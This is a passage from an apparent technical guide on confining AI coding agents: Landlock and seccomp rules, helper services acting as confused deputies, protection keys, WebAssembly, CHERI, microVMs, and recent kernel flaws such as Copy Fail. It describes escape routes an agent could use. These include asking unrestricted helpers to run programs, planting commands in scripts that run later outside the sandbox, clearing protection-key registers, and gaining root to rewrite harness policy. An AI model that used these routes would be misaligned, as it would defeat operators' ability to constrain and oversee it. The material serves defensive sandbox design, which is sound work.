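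The harness should therefore close descriptors by default and keep a short list of exceptions. It can mark each descriptor to close automatically at exec. But this fails if a library doesn't set the mark, and it has no effect when the agent's code runs in the child without exec. Closing everything above the three standard descriptors, as in step 3, covers both cases.

If the standard descriptors lead to the user's terminal, the agent's program can read what the user types. Capsicum can limit each descriptor separately. Its developers restricted the standard input of tcpdump, which records network traffic, so that tcpdump could get information about the input but not read it. On Linux, the harness can give the agent's program pipes instead of a terminal.

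Landlock's rights to shorten a file and to send device commands also attach to a descriptor when a process opens it, and they stay with the descriptor if one process sends it to another over a local socket. A trusted program can use this to give the agent access to one file without a general rule, but a careless program can give it too much access this way.

### Helpers that act on request

Child processes inherit a restriction, but it doesn't bind programs that were already running outside it. Many Linux desktops run a service manager for each user, which starts programs on request. If the agent's shell can reach the service manager, it can request a new program that runs as the manager's child, with none of the shell's limits. A container service that accepts commands through a local socket and a program that holds the user's login keys present the same danger. Security engineers call a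 program that misuses its own authority on another's behalf a confused deputy.

The remedy is to stop the agent's process from reaching such helpers. Most of them listen on local sockets, which Landlock could restrict only in part until recently. ABI 6 covered sockets without file names. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, describes a right that extends this to sockets that appear as files. A ruleset can refuse connections to all sockets of this second kind, then allow one directory containing only the proxy's socket. Processes inside the same restriction can still connect to each other. On older kernels, the operator can hide the socket files in a separate mount namespace, or use seccomp to refuse local sockets if the agent's tools can work without them.

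Other systems have similar controls. Pledge has separate promises for local sockets and for sending and receiving descriptors, and Seatbelt profiles can limit which system services a process may look up.

The agent can also pass commands to an unrestricted program through a file. If the agent is allowed to edit a script that the user's editor or build system later runs outside the sandbox, that program will run the agent's commands with the user's rights. The restrictions on the agent's process don't prevent this, because the process only writes to a file it is allowed to change. The operator has to keep such files out of the writable directory or run the later program under the same restrictions.

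The harness is also a helper, because it acts on the model's requests with rights that the shell lacks. If it runs a file-editing tool in its own process, the shell's ruleset doesn't apply to the edit. The harness must either run the tool in a restricted process or check the file path itself.

### Operations outside the policy language

Even a complete Landlock ruleset can't yet restrict every file operation. According to Salaün's documentation for ABI 12, a process can still read a file's size and dates, lock the file, and change its owner, permission bits, timestamps or extended attributes, if ordinary permissions allow. If the agent runs as the user who owns the policy file, the ruleset keeps it from writing to the file, but the agent may still be able to make the file unreadable to the harness. Giving the file to a different user prevents this, as does a read-only mount if the agent has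 no other path to the file.

Landlock's network rights cover only TCP and UDP, so handling every one of them still doesn't block all network access. Early kernels mistakenly applied the TCP rights to some other protocols, such as Multipath TCP, which can spread one connection over several network paths, but a later fix removed that restriction. In the worked example, the seccomp filter closes the gap by refusing every socket that isn't local. A separate network namespace with no outside connection would also close it.

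Many containers use OverlayFS, a file system that combines a read-only base and a writable upper directory into one visible tree. A Landlock rule set on the upper directory has no effect on the combined tree, and vice versa, so the harness should set its rules on the paths that the agent will use.

A seccomp filter checks system calls, but one permitted call can carry many different operations. The Linux interface io_uring lets a program queue requests, including ones to open files and make connections, in memory it shares with the kernel. The filter runs on the calls that set up and operate this queue, but not on each request in it. The usual solution is to block the call that creates the queue. Landlock's file and network checks still apply to the requests because the kernel performs those checks when it carries out each operation.

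### When a restriction fails to load

A kernel may lack Landlock, or have it built in but switched off at startup. An older kernel may support Landlock without the rights that a harness needs. Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program checks the kernel's Landlock version, removes the rights that the kernel doesn't support and enforces the rest. If Landlock is missing, the sample code prints a message and returns without an error.

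Running with whatever protection is available is sensible for an application that adds Landlock as an extra defence against its own bugs. A document viewer with some protection is better than one with none, and its users would be annoyed if it refused to start. This reasoning does not apply to a harness that has told its user that commands have no network access, or that has stopped asking for approval because the sandbox is supposed to contain the commands.

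Suppose the harness in the example ran the sample code on a kernel with ABI 3 and had no seccomp filter. The code would remove all network rights, enforce the file rules and report success. The shell could not write outside /work, as expected, but it could connect to any host, and the return value of the final call would not reveal this.

The harness should specify beforehand which rights are essential. If the kernel doesn't support one of them, the harness should refuse to start the shell or go back to asking a person to approve each command. It may continue without a right that another control covers. For example, with the socket filter from step 7 in place, Landlock's network rights are a second layer of protection, so the harness could run on a kernel without them.

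Testing the restrictions catches mistakes that error codes miss, such as a rule for the wrong path. The harness can start a small test program in place of the shell and have it try to write outside /work and connect to a local test server. If either attempt succeeds, the harness should not run the agent's commands under those restrictions. The harness can also configure Landlock to log refusals that occur after exec, which the kernel doesn't log by default. Many refusals will come from ordinary programs that expect more access, but the log still shows the operator what the agent's commands tried to do.

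## Protecting memory from code in the same process

If a harness runs the agent's Python code in its own interpreter, the two share one process and its memory, so process restrictions can't separate them. The harness could start a second process for the agent's code, or divide its own process so that one part holds the policy page and another runs the agent's code. Protection keys divide a process using a feature of ordinary processors, WebAssembly uses a compiler, and CHERI uses a new kind of pointer that needs special hardware.

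Such a division protects memory from an agent only if the agent's code can't move the boundary or get the kernel to access memory on the other side.

### How protection keys work

A protection key is a number that the kernel attaches to a page by writing it into the page table. Intel processors set aside four bits for it, which gives 16 keys, numbered 0 to 15. A 32-bit register called PKRU has two bits for each key. According to Intel's processor manual, bit 2i disables reading and writing for key i, and bit 2i + 1 disables only writing.

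Suppose the harness gives the policy page key 3. The bits for this key are bits 6 and 7, counting from 0. Bit 6 has the value 2⁶ = 64, or 0x40 in hexadecimal, and bit 7 has the value 2⁷ = 128, or 0x80. If all the other bits are zero, the register has one of these values:

| Register | Bits set for key 3 | What code can do with the policy page |
|---|---|---|
| 0x00 | None | Read and write |
| 0x80 | Write disable | Read |
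| 0x40 | Access disable | Neither |
| 0xC0 | Both | Neither |

Keys can only take rights away, so a page that the page table marks as read-only stays read-only whatever the register contains. Each thread has its own register value. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* says that on Intel processors the keys don't affect instruction fetches, so a program can still run code on a page that it can't read. Arm's version has eight keys on Linux and can also restrict execution.

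Keys are fast because the harness can switch write access on and off without a system call. To update its list, it clears the 0x80 bit, writes the new host and sets the bit again, changing the register each time with one instruction, WRPKRU. Attaching a different key to a page does need a system call. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) measured that call at around 450 cycles on an Intel server processor. A program therefore attaches its keys once and then changes only the register. This suits a harness that has to change its list during a session, which it can't do on a sealed, read-only page.

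### Why keys alone do not bind an agent

Any code in the process can execute WRPKRU without involving the kernel. If the agent's code can include its own machine instructions, it can clear the 0x80 bit in the PKRU register just as the harness does. A seal stops the process from attaching another key to the page, but it doesn't protect the register, which isn't part of the mapping.

Protection keys work better against an attacker who can only corrupt memory, because that attacker has to divert the program to an existing WRPKRU instruction with a suitable value in place. The V8 engineers whose work led to mseal therefore wanted to combine keys with control-flow integrity. If the attacker can run arbitrary code, the defense must control the use of WRPKRU itself.

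### Controlling the instruction

Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, divide a process into a trusted part with its own key and an untrusted part that may behave in any way at all. The untrusted part can reach the trusted part only through a call gate, a short piece of code that works as follows:

1. It sets the register to allow access to the trusted memory.
2. It goes directly to a fixed entry point in the trusted code, which might check a host against the policy page.
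3. When the trusted code finishes, the gate sets the register to close the trusted memory again.
4. It compares the value it has just set with the expected one and ends the program if they differ.
5. It returns to the untrusted code.

Step 4 is needed because an attacker might jump straight into step 3 with a different value prepared. The check then ends the program before the attacker can use the access.

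ERIM must also ensure that no other usable copy of the instruction exists. WRPKRU is three bytes long, and instructions on Intel processors can start at any byte, so those bytes can occur by accident inside a longer instruction or across two neighbouring ones. ERIM scans every page before the process may execute it. It accepts a WRPKRU only if a trusted entry point or the check from step 4 follows immediately. It also requires a check after XRSTOR, another instruction that can change the register. To keep unscanned code out, ERIM intercepts requests to make memory executable and relies on the kernel to prevent pages from being writable and executable at once.

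Accidental copies of the two instructions are rare. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues searched 204,370 program files from five Linux distributions and found 1,213 occurrences in code. A standard tool could disassemble 1,023 of them, and ERIM's rewriter replaced all of those with harmless equivalents.

Hedayati, Gravani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Hodor* that nobody can reliably rewrite arbitrary Intel programs, because no general method can always tell where instructions begin. This problem affects which programs ERIM can run more than it affects safety, since ERIM can refuse a page it fails to rewrite.

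Hodor leaves the program's code unchanged. A trusted loader lists every WRPKRU instruction outside the approved gates, and the kernel uses the processor's debug registers to interrupt the program just before it executes one, then decides whether to let it continue. An Intel processor has only four such registers, so the kernel reassigns them as the program runs and keeps pages non-executable if they contain WRPKRU instructions that no register covers. Only two of about 108,000 executable files in Fedora 29 contained five or more WRPKRU instructions. Hodor's modified kernel also blocks changes to the protected mappings unless the trusted code requests them.

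Both groups measured the cost on servers that cross the boundary very often:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| ERIM, keeping the encryption keys of the NGINX web server in trusted memory | At most 4.8 per cent less throughput |
| ERIM, the same server delivering Wikipedia pages | 2.7 per cent less throughput |
| ERIM, separating the SQLite database from the JavaScript program that uses it | 4.3 per cent more running time on average |
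| Hodor, the Silo database with very small transactions | 9.85 per cent less throughput |
| Hodor, the Redis database | 2.78 per cent less throughput |

The SQLite test most closely resembles a harness with agent-written code, because it protects a language runtime from an untrusted library written in C. A round trip across Hodor's boundary took 105 cycles, compared with 577 for switching page tables through a system call.

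In one variant of ERIM, untrusted code can always read the trusted memory but never write to it, which suits the policy page. With this variant, the register in the example contains 0x80 whenever the agent's code is running.

Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues also describe an extension that would force the agent's code to check the page before opening a connection. Untrusted code can't change the register freely, so the kernel can use the register's value to identify which part of the process is making a system call, and can refuse sockets to the untrusted part. The agent's code would then have to go through the gate, where trusted code checks the host.

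### Kernel interfaces that ignore keys

The kernel normally respects protection keys when it acts for a program. If a program makes a system call to read a file into a page that the register blocks access to, the call fails. But Linux has many ways to reach a process's memory, and some do not check the register. For example, according to the Linux kernel documentation, kernel threads such as those that serve io_uring use a default register value instead of the process's own. An operator can close that gap by blocking io_uring.

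*PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that gaps of this sort defeated the isolation in two published systems, ERIM and Hodor. The attacks used the kernel as a confused deputy and needed no flaw in it, because its interfaces were working as intended. The researchers attribute the problem to a difference in security models, because the kernel treats the whole process as one subject, while protection keys divide it into parts that must be protected from each other.

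An ordinary seccomp filter on system calls can't read the register, so it can't distinguish the trusted part of the process from the untrusted part. Connor and colleagues instead extended a sandbox based on ptrace, in which a second process inspects the calls. Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues (2022) report in *Jenny* that this reduced NGINX's throughput by 60 per cent.

Jenny uses a small kernel module to send system calls from untrusted code to a trusted monitor in the same process. The monitor can apply different rules to each part of the process, and a part can impose further rules on code it loads. The overhead on NGINX was between 0 and 5 per cent, so adequate filtering doesn't have to be slow.

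It is harder to know whether the filtering is complete. Schrammel and colleagues found further unsafe calls by manually reading the documentation, and they did not attempt an automated search that might have found them all. Later kernels may also add new calls. A harness can reduce this risk by allowing the agent's code to make only a short list of calls, if the code can work with just those.

Hardware designers have tried to remove the need to control WRPKRU. Donky, which Jenny builds on, proposes a processor in which only the monitor can change the register, so nobody has to scan programs for the instruction. *Complets* (2026) describes a related Arm design, the second version of the Permission Overlay Extension, in which memory access depends partly on where the running code is located and the operating system manages the permission tables. The agent's code could not give itself the harness's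 rights by changing a register, but the kernel would still have to enforce the separation between them when it handles system calls.

### Isolation by compilation: WebAssembly

WebAssembly avoids these difficulties by never running the untrusted program's own machine code. Developers can compile C, Rust and other languages to WebAssembly, which is a compact instruction format. A program called a runtime checks each compiled module, known as the guest, and translates it into machine code. The guest can't contain WRPKRU or a system call, because WebAssembly has no instructions for them.

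A typical guest keeps its data in one linear memory, an array of bytes with addresses that start at 0. Suppose the array has 1,048,576 bytes, so the last address is 1,048,575. An access to four bytes starting at 1,048,574 would run past the end, so the runtime stops the guest. Many runtimes avoid most explicit bounds checks by leaving a large unmapped area after the array, so an access beyond the end causes a page fault.

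The guest's machine code and return addresses are outside its linear memory, so it can't address them. It calls functions by number, and the runtime checks that the number exists and that the function has the expected type. A bug in the guest can make it call the wrong function of that type, but can't make it jump into the middle of an instruction.

The guest can affect things outside its memory only by calling an import, a function that the host program supplies when it loads the module. A guest without imports can only compute. If the harness supplies a function that connects to a named server, that function can check the name against the policy page in the harness's own memory before it opens the connection. The agent can't skip this check, whatever WebAssembly it writes.

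This protection depends on what the imports allow. If one of them runs shell commands for the harness, the boundary around the memory makes little difference.

The host must also treat data it reads from the guest as untrusted. *Wemby's Web* examined websites that use WebAssembly on 37,797 domains and found that 29,411 of them (77.81 per cent) fully trusted data from sources that an attacker might control. Many websites passed text from the module's memory to functions that run it as JavaScript, so anyone who can corrupt that memory can control the page. A harness has the same vulnerability if it inserts a guest's output into a command and runs that command with the harness's own permissions.

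### What WebAssembly leaves writable

Linear memory has no read-only pages. When a C program is compiled to native code, its constants normally go on pages that the program can't write to. In a WebAssembly module, they are in linear memory with the other data, and any write within that memory can change them. If the harness's author compiled the host list into the guest as a constant, the agent's code could overwrite it. The copy in the harness's own memory would be unaffected.

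*Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) found that WebAssembly brings back many classic vulnerabilities that common defences had made unexploitable in native programs. *Bento* (Draissi and Davi, 2026) still treats WebAssembly's single linear memory as a weakness, and presents a tool that hardens compiled modules by rewriting them, without needing the source code.

A harness should keep trusted data outside the guest and run programs that shouldn't trust each other in separate guests. It also depends on the runtime's compiler, because a translation error could let the guest read or write memory elsewhere in the process. These compilers are large, so it makes sense to run the whole runtime in a restricted process as well.

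The V8 sandbox in Chrome assumes that an attacker has already corrupted memory that JavaScript uses, and tries to confine the damage to one reserved range of addresses. Objects inside the range refer to each other by their distance from its start, and to anything outside it through a table that the attacker can't write to. Chrome still runs web pages in separate, restricted processes.

### Pointers that carry their own limits: CHERI

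An ordinary pointer is a number, so a program can compute a pointer to any address. CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and SRI International developed, replaces pointers with capabilities, which are unrelated to Linux's capabilities. A CHERI capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers and permissions such as read, write and execute.

Each capability also has a tag, a single bit that the hardware stores separately and that programs can't set. If a program overwrites any part of a capability in memory with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and any attempt to use the result as a pointer then fails. The agent's code can therefore copy a capability but can't construct one from numbers.

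A program can derive a new capability from one it already has, but the new one cannot extend beyond the original's bounds or have additional permissions. Suppose the harness has a capability to read and write the policy page, bytes 409,600 to 413,695. It derives a read-only capability and gives that to the agent's code. The code can derive a third capability from its copy, perhaps for only the first 100 bytes, but it cannot restore the write permission or extend the bounds to byte 413,696.

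This rule holds for any machine instructions in the agent's code, so the harness doesn't have to scan the code. But the harness must not leave a wider capability in any register or memory that the agent's code can reach, just as it must not leave the policy file open in a child process.

Capabilities can also cover much smaller areas of memory than keys can, such as a single host name. A key applies to whole pages, so *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* rules keys out for protecting individual objects.

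System calls need separate controls because a capability for memory doesn't determine whether code may open a socket. In CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, programs pass the kernel capabilities instead of plain addresses. The kernel uses these capabilities when it reads or writes the program's memory, so an ordinary system call can't access memory that the caller couldn't access itself. The kernel or a trusted monitor still has to prevent the agent's part of the process from accessing the network directly.

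### The Morello proof and the available hardware

Arm built CHERI into an experimental processor called Morello. In *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues prove a theorem about Morello's instruction set, and a computer program checked every step of the proof. The theorem concerns all the capabilities that a piece of code can reach, starting from its registers and following pointers through memory. Whatever instructions the code executes, it can't add to the rights in that set until control passes to another part of the system in one of the permitted ways.

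The proof uses Arm's official definition of the instruction set, which describes what each instruction must do. It shows that on a processor that follows this definition, no sequence of instructions can turn a read-only capability for the policy page into a writable one. It doesn't show that the chip's circuits match the definition, or that the software hands out the right capabilities.

*Morello-Cerise* (2025) extends this work to the secure encapsulation of software components, which is close to what a harness needs. It also explains that testing isn't enough, because the protection has to work against arbitrary unknown code. Anderson made much the same point about tiger teams in 1972.

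Arm describes the Morello board as a research prototype whose technology could go into future hardware if it proves successful. Developers can also buy boards, such as lowRISC's Sonata, with small CHERI processors for embedded devices. Coding agents normally run on laptops and servers with ordinary Intel, AMD or Arm processors, which don't have CHERI, so few operators can use it for this purpose in 2026.

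### Choosing between them

| | Protection keys with a controlled instruction | WebAssembly | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may run | Native code, after inspection | Modules compiled to WebAssembly, including interpreters | Native code, with programs recompiled to use capabilities |
| Cost | Under 10 per cent in the ERIM, Hodor and Jenny results given above, but 22 per cent in an ERIM test with 16 million crossings a second | Translation and memory checks, and a call to the host for every outside action | New hardware, recompilation and pointers twice as large |
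| Trusted computing base | Processor, kernel, loader, and the inspection code or monitor | Processor, kernel, the runtime with its compiler, and the imports | Processor, kernel, and the code that distributes capabilities |

WebAssembly's memory checks are a form of software fault isolation, an older family of techniques. Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 42 per cent for one such system, Native Client, but that figure is a poor guide to the slowdown in a current WebAssembly runtime, which can use the page table for much of the checking.

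WebAssembly is the most practical of the three for a harness that only has to run short Python scripts. The developer can use a Python interpreter already compiled to WebAssembly and supply a few imports. Protection keys make more sense when the agent's code needs existing native libraries, but the developer then has to maintain the instruction scanning and the system call rules.

For many harnesses, a separate process would be simpler than any of these. Switching between processes took 4,426 cycles on Hedayati and colleagues' 2.2 GHz test machine. If a proxy in another process checked 1,000 hosts a second for the agent's code, with two switches per check, the switches would use 8.9 million cycles a second, or 0.4 per cent of one processor core. A coding agent opens far fewer connections. Saving most of those cycles matters for a web server that uses its encryption keys a million times a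 second, but makes little difference when the protected memory is a policy page.

An agent with a shell needs a separate process anyway. Schrammel and colleagues note that in-process isolation is incompatible with exec, which a coding agent calls whenever it runs a compiler, test or version-control command.

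## Shared kernels, guest kernels and hypervisors

Process restrictions are only as reliable as the kernel that enforces them. The seal on a mapping is a bit in kernel memory, as are the data for Landlock's layers, seccomp filters, file seals, mount flags and page tables. An agent that can write to kernel memory can clear the seal, detach its seccomp filters or map the proxy's policy page into its own process.

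An operator can reduce this risk by running the agent on a different kernel from the one that guards the policy page. A more privileged component, such as a hypervisor, can also protect some of a kernel's memory from the kernel itself.

### Kernel flaws that change read-only data

An agent may not need full control of the kernel to change the host list. Linux keeps recently used file contents in the page cache, an area of memory that serves every process on the machine. Several kernel flaws have let an ordinary process change cached data it was only allowed to read.

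Dirty COW, a flaw in Linux's copy-on-write mechanism disclosed in October 2016, had been in the kernel since 2007. It let a write to a private mapping reach the original file. Dirty Pipe, disclosed in March 2022, had a similar effect on kernels from version 5.8 onward. Developers fixed it in versions 5.16.11, 5.15.25 and 5.10.102.

A third flaw of this kind, Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), became public on 29 April 2026. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it using an AI-based analysis tool. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), an unprivileged user can write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file and thereby become root. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* reports that the flaw has neither Dirty COW's dependence on timing, which could make an attack fail, nor Dirty Pipe's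 limits on where in a file an attacker could write.

The CERT Coordination Center gives 4.17 as the first affected kernel version, while the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) gives 4.14. Both date the flaw to 2017, when 4.14 came out, so 4.14 is more likely to be right. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and says it affects all major distributions with kernels released since 2017. The fix is a kernel update that makes the faulty cryptographic code write its output to a separate place. Until they can install it, operators can disable the module that contains the code.

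Copy Fail defeats most of the file protections in the earlier sections. A read-only mount or an immutable attribute makes the kernel refuse requests to write, but Copy Fail makes the kernel write by mistake, without checking either protection. The file on disk stays the same, so integrity checks on the disk find nothing wrong. A sealed memory file is probably no safer, since its contents are in the page cache too. If the proxy rereads the policy file after such a write, it gets the altered list. The four-byte write can't reach a copy that the proxy made earlier in its own private memory, but an agent that becomes root on the host can change that copy too.

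Similar flaws followed within weeks. *Copy Fail and Its Descendants* (Rice, 2026) traces all of them to kernel code that modifies data in place without checking whether it belongs to a cached file.

| Flaw | Public in 2026 | Affected part of Linux | Fix or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500) | 7 May | IPsec encryption and the RxRPC network protocol | Developers merged patches the same day |
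| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | 13 May | Handling of network packets | The Dirty Frag patch had made an older flaw exploitable, and a variant needed another patch |
| PinTheft (CVE-2026-43494) | Shortly afterwards | The RDS network protocol | Among common distributions, only Arch Linux includes the module by default |

The patches for Dirty Frag were already on a public mailing list when someone else published an attack on 7 May, five days before the planned disclosure. Rice says the time between a kernel fix and a working attack has shrunk from weeks to hours. An operator who updates kernels once a month can therefore no longer assume that the update will come before a working attack.

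A narrow system call filter can keep a program from reaching a flaw before anyone has found it. To reach the faulty code in Copy Fail, a program has to create a special type of socket, and the CERT Coordination Center recommends blocking that type in containers. The shell in the earlier example could create only local sockets, so it could not have used Copy Fail. The same filter also blocks the socket types used by the RxRPC and RDS protocols. But this works only when the flaw is in an interface the agent doesn't need, and a coding agent needs files, memory and processes.

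### One system call on three kinds of sandbox

Suppose the agent's Python script opens /work/data.csv and reads it.

In a container, the script's system call goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel runs any seccomp filter, finds the file among the mounts visible to the container, checks the permissions and returns the data. The container has its own view of files, processes and networks, but the same kernel code, in the same memory, handles requests from the container, the host and every other container.

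gVisor puts another program in between. Its main part, the Sentry, handles Linux system calls without running as part of the host's kernel. The script's call goes to the Sentry, which looks up the file in its own tables. A helper called the Gofer gives the Sentry access to the real file, and the Sentry then asks the host's kernel for the data. As *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) explains, the Sentry can handle most calls itself but passes some work to the host, which makes its isolation weaker than a virtual machine's.

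A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, so that it starts quickly and uses little memory. Amazon's Firecracker is a program that runs microVMs, and Kata Containers uses lightweight virtual machines to run ordinary containers. The script's call goes to the guest kernel, which checks the permissions and looks for the file in its own page cache. If it needs data from the disk, the steps are:

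1. A driver in the guest kernel writes a request into memory that it shares with the virtual machine monitor, the host program that provides the guest's devices. Firecracker is one of these monitors.
2. The driver signals the monitor.
3. The monitor reads the data from a file on the host that serves as the guest's disk, using an ordinary system call.
4. It puts the data in the shared memory and signals the guest.

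The host's kernel never receives the script's request to open a file. It sees only the monitor reading part of a disk image.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) traced the system calls that reached the host's kernel while each type of sandbox repeatedly ran a short Python program. The container made 62 different calls, gVisor 41, Firecracker 13 and Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor for microVMs, 8. The filters that restrict these calls allow more than the sandboxes used in the test. Firecracker's filter permits 55 calls, gVisor's permits 84, and Docker's standard container filter permits 361 without conditions.

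### What each sandbox leaves exposed

| Sandbox | What the agent can attack directly | What a flaw in the host's kernel means |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The agent can use any flaw that its permitted system calls reach |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Most flaws are out of reach, except through the calls the Sentry makes |
| microVM | The guest kernel, then the monitor and the hypervisor | The agent has to take over the monitor first, or find the flaw in code that serves virtual machines |

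Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published flaws in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, compared with 11 in the five sandbox engines they studied. Most kernel flaws are in drivers or features that a sandboxed program can't reach, so the ratio overstates the difference in risk. But a container is secure only if the part of the kernel it can reach has no exploitable flaw.

Copy Fail worked directly from a container. The CERT Coordination Center notes that the guest kernel in a microVM has the same flaw, but that an attacker can't use it to escape to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov expect the flaw to have little effect on gVisor, because its Sentry doesn't forward the calls involved.

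The sandbox engines have flaws too. Of the 11 that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found, seven could help an attacker get out of the sandbox:

- runc, which starts containers for Docker, had four. Three of these became public together in November 2025 and resembled flaws that its developers had fixed in earlier years.
- Firecracker had two, both in 2026. One was in the code for a virtual device, and the other was in the program that sets up Firecracker's own confinement.
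- Cloud Hypervisor had one, in its virtual disk. According to its advisory, an attacker could turn it into a complete escape.
- gVisor had none.
- libkrun, the engine of a product named microsandbox, had no published flaws of any kind. It also has no public program of automated testing, so this may only mean that few people have looked.

Firecracker allows fewer system calls than gVisor, yet it had two such flaws and gVisor had none. Its system call filter limits what an attacker can do after taking over the monitor, but it doesn't remove flaws from the monitor's code. These counts are too small to rank the engines, but they show that a microVM's boundary can be breached and that operators have to update its monitor as they would a kernel.

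Anderson's third requirement, that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse, favours the microVM. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines of code, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, while Linux has tens of millions. However, Firecracker runs on a Linux host and uses KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, so the host's kernel is still part of the trusted computing base. The agent can send requests to much less of that kernel, though.

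Isolation also depends on how a product uses its engine. Daytona, a sandbox product, starts its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off the standard system call filter. An operator can't restore the filter without changing Daytona's code. Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, gave programs in the guest access to the interface for creating more virtual machines. An operator who doesn't need nested virtual machines can switch this access off.

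A separate kernel protects only what is outside it. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes hosted agent platforms that put the harness in the same microVM as the tools it starts. An agent that used Copy Fail there would gain control of the guest kernel and could rewrite the harness's settings, its record of approvals and any policy page in its memory. The host and other customers would be safe, but the limits on this agent would be gone.

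### What isolation costs

*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a competing system, has the most detailed recent measurements. It times a small web program that returns 32 bytes, from the request to the first answer, including sandbox creation. It then replays a recorded sequence of requests, creating a new sandbox for each one, and raises the rate until the server can no longer keep up.

| | Start to first answer | Start from a saved snapshot | Later round trips | Highest rate of new sandboxes | Peak memory at that rate |
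|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | – | 121 µs | 4,310 per second | 553 MiB |
| gVisor | 161 ms | – | 387 µs | 8.6 per second | 151 MiB |
| Firecracker | 1,055 ms | 69 ms | 240 µs | 43 per second | 2,211 MiB |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 1,048 ms | 41 ms | 195 µs | 43 per second | 5,479 MiB |

The times are medians. The memory figures aren't directly comparable, because each system ran at a different rate, but they show how much memory a full guest kernel can add. Starting from snapshots reduced peak memory to 382 MiB for Firecracker and 125 MiB for Cloud Hypervisor at the same rate.

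Start-up times vary a lot between tests. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), from the maker of a rival product, reports 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. In both sources, virtual machines start more slowly than gVisor.

These differences matter to a service that creates a sandbox for every web request. They matter less to a coding agent, which may use one sandbox for an hour and spend much of that time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers agents used in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a response from the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Sequential file reads were 20 to 40 per cent slower, which could be noticeable when an agent compiles a large project.

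*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) measured lower web server throughput with Kata than with ordinary containers at almost every file size. Virtual machines can do better when many sandboxes share a busy host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-intensive program and added more like it every ten minutes. The first program slowed down in a container and in gVisor because the programs competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. It kept its speed in Firecracker because each guest kernel managed memory it had already received.

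Memory is probably the largest overhead of running an agent in a microVM. Wu and colleagues observe that a guest uses little memory while the harness waits for the model and much more when a tool runs, but the host's memory use stays near the peak. Their system signals to the host which memory it can take back. With three coding agents, it reduced memory use by 34 to 45 per cent and made the harness 1 to 5 per cent slower.

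### Fixes that do not reach the sandbox

A sandbox product includes or downloads a particular version of its engine. If the product's developers don't change that version, its users don't get the engine's security fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked five products in May 2026:

| Product | Engine | How current the engine was |
|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | Same version for at least 471 days, while 12 newer releases appeared |
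| E2B, on the operator's own servers | Firecracker | Same default version for 399 days |
| E2B's cloud service | Firecracker | The version isn't public |
| microsandbox | libkrun | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | gVisor | Current |
| Daytona, installed as documented | runc | Current |

The long periods don't mean that users had a known flaw for more than a year. Arrakis had gone at least 90 days without the fix for a critical Cloud Hypervisor flaw that could reveal the host's data, and at least seven without the fix for the possible escape. E2B's default version had lacked the fix for the Firecracker device flaw for at least 44 days. In all three cases the engine's developers had published the fix with the warning, so the delay was in updating the products.

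gVisor's developers work in a different order. They fixed four flaws between 165 and 458 days before publishing a description of them, so users who had installed the regular updates already had the fixes. A product that stayed on an old gVisor version would have had no warning that it needed them.

Daytona, the container product, was more up to date than two of the microVM products, so an operator has to check both the type of isolation and the version in use. This table describes only one moment in 2026. The guest kernel also needs updates, because it protects anything the operator keeps inside the guest.

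### Page tables that the guest kernel cannot change

In a virtual machine, the processor translates an address twice. Suppose the policy page is at virtual page 100. The guest kernel's page table maps it to page 812 of what the guest treats as physical memory. The hypervisor's table, called a second-level page table, maps guest page 812 to real page 5,300. Both tables have permission bits, and the processor allows a write only if both tables permit it.

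The guest kernel can't change the second table. If the hypervisor marks guest page 812 read-only in that table, every guest write to that page fails, even if the agent controls the guest kernel and marks virtual page 100 writable.

The guest kernel can still change the mapping. If it points virtual page 100 at guest page 930, which holds a longer list, a program that reads virtual page 100 gets the wrong hosts. Some newer Intel processors also let the hypervisor control the first translation for chosen addresses.

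Microsoft, Linux developers and Apple have all tried to protect a kernel from its own compromised code, though Apple's design doesn't use a second-level table.

| Mechanism | What it protects | State |
|---|---|---|
| Windows memory integrity, also known as hypervisor-protected code integrity | Kernel code. Only code that passes a signature check can run in the kernel, and no kernel page can be writable and executable at once | In Windows 10 and 11, and on by default in new Windows 11 installations on suitable hardware |
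| Heki, for Linux guests on KVM | Kernel code and read-only data, and processor settings that enforce memory protection | A proposal, posted for comment in 2023 and 2024 |
| Apple's Secure Page Table Monitor | The page tables themselves, and through them the rules about which code may run | In use on iPhones with the A15 chip or later, since iOS 17 |

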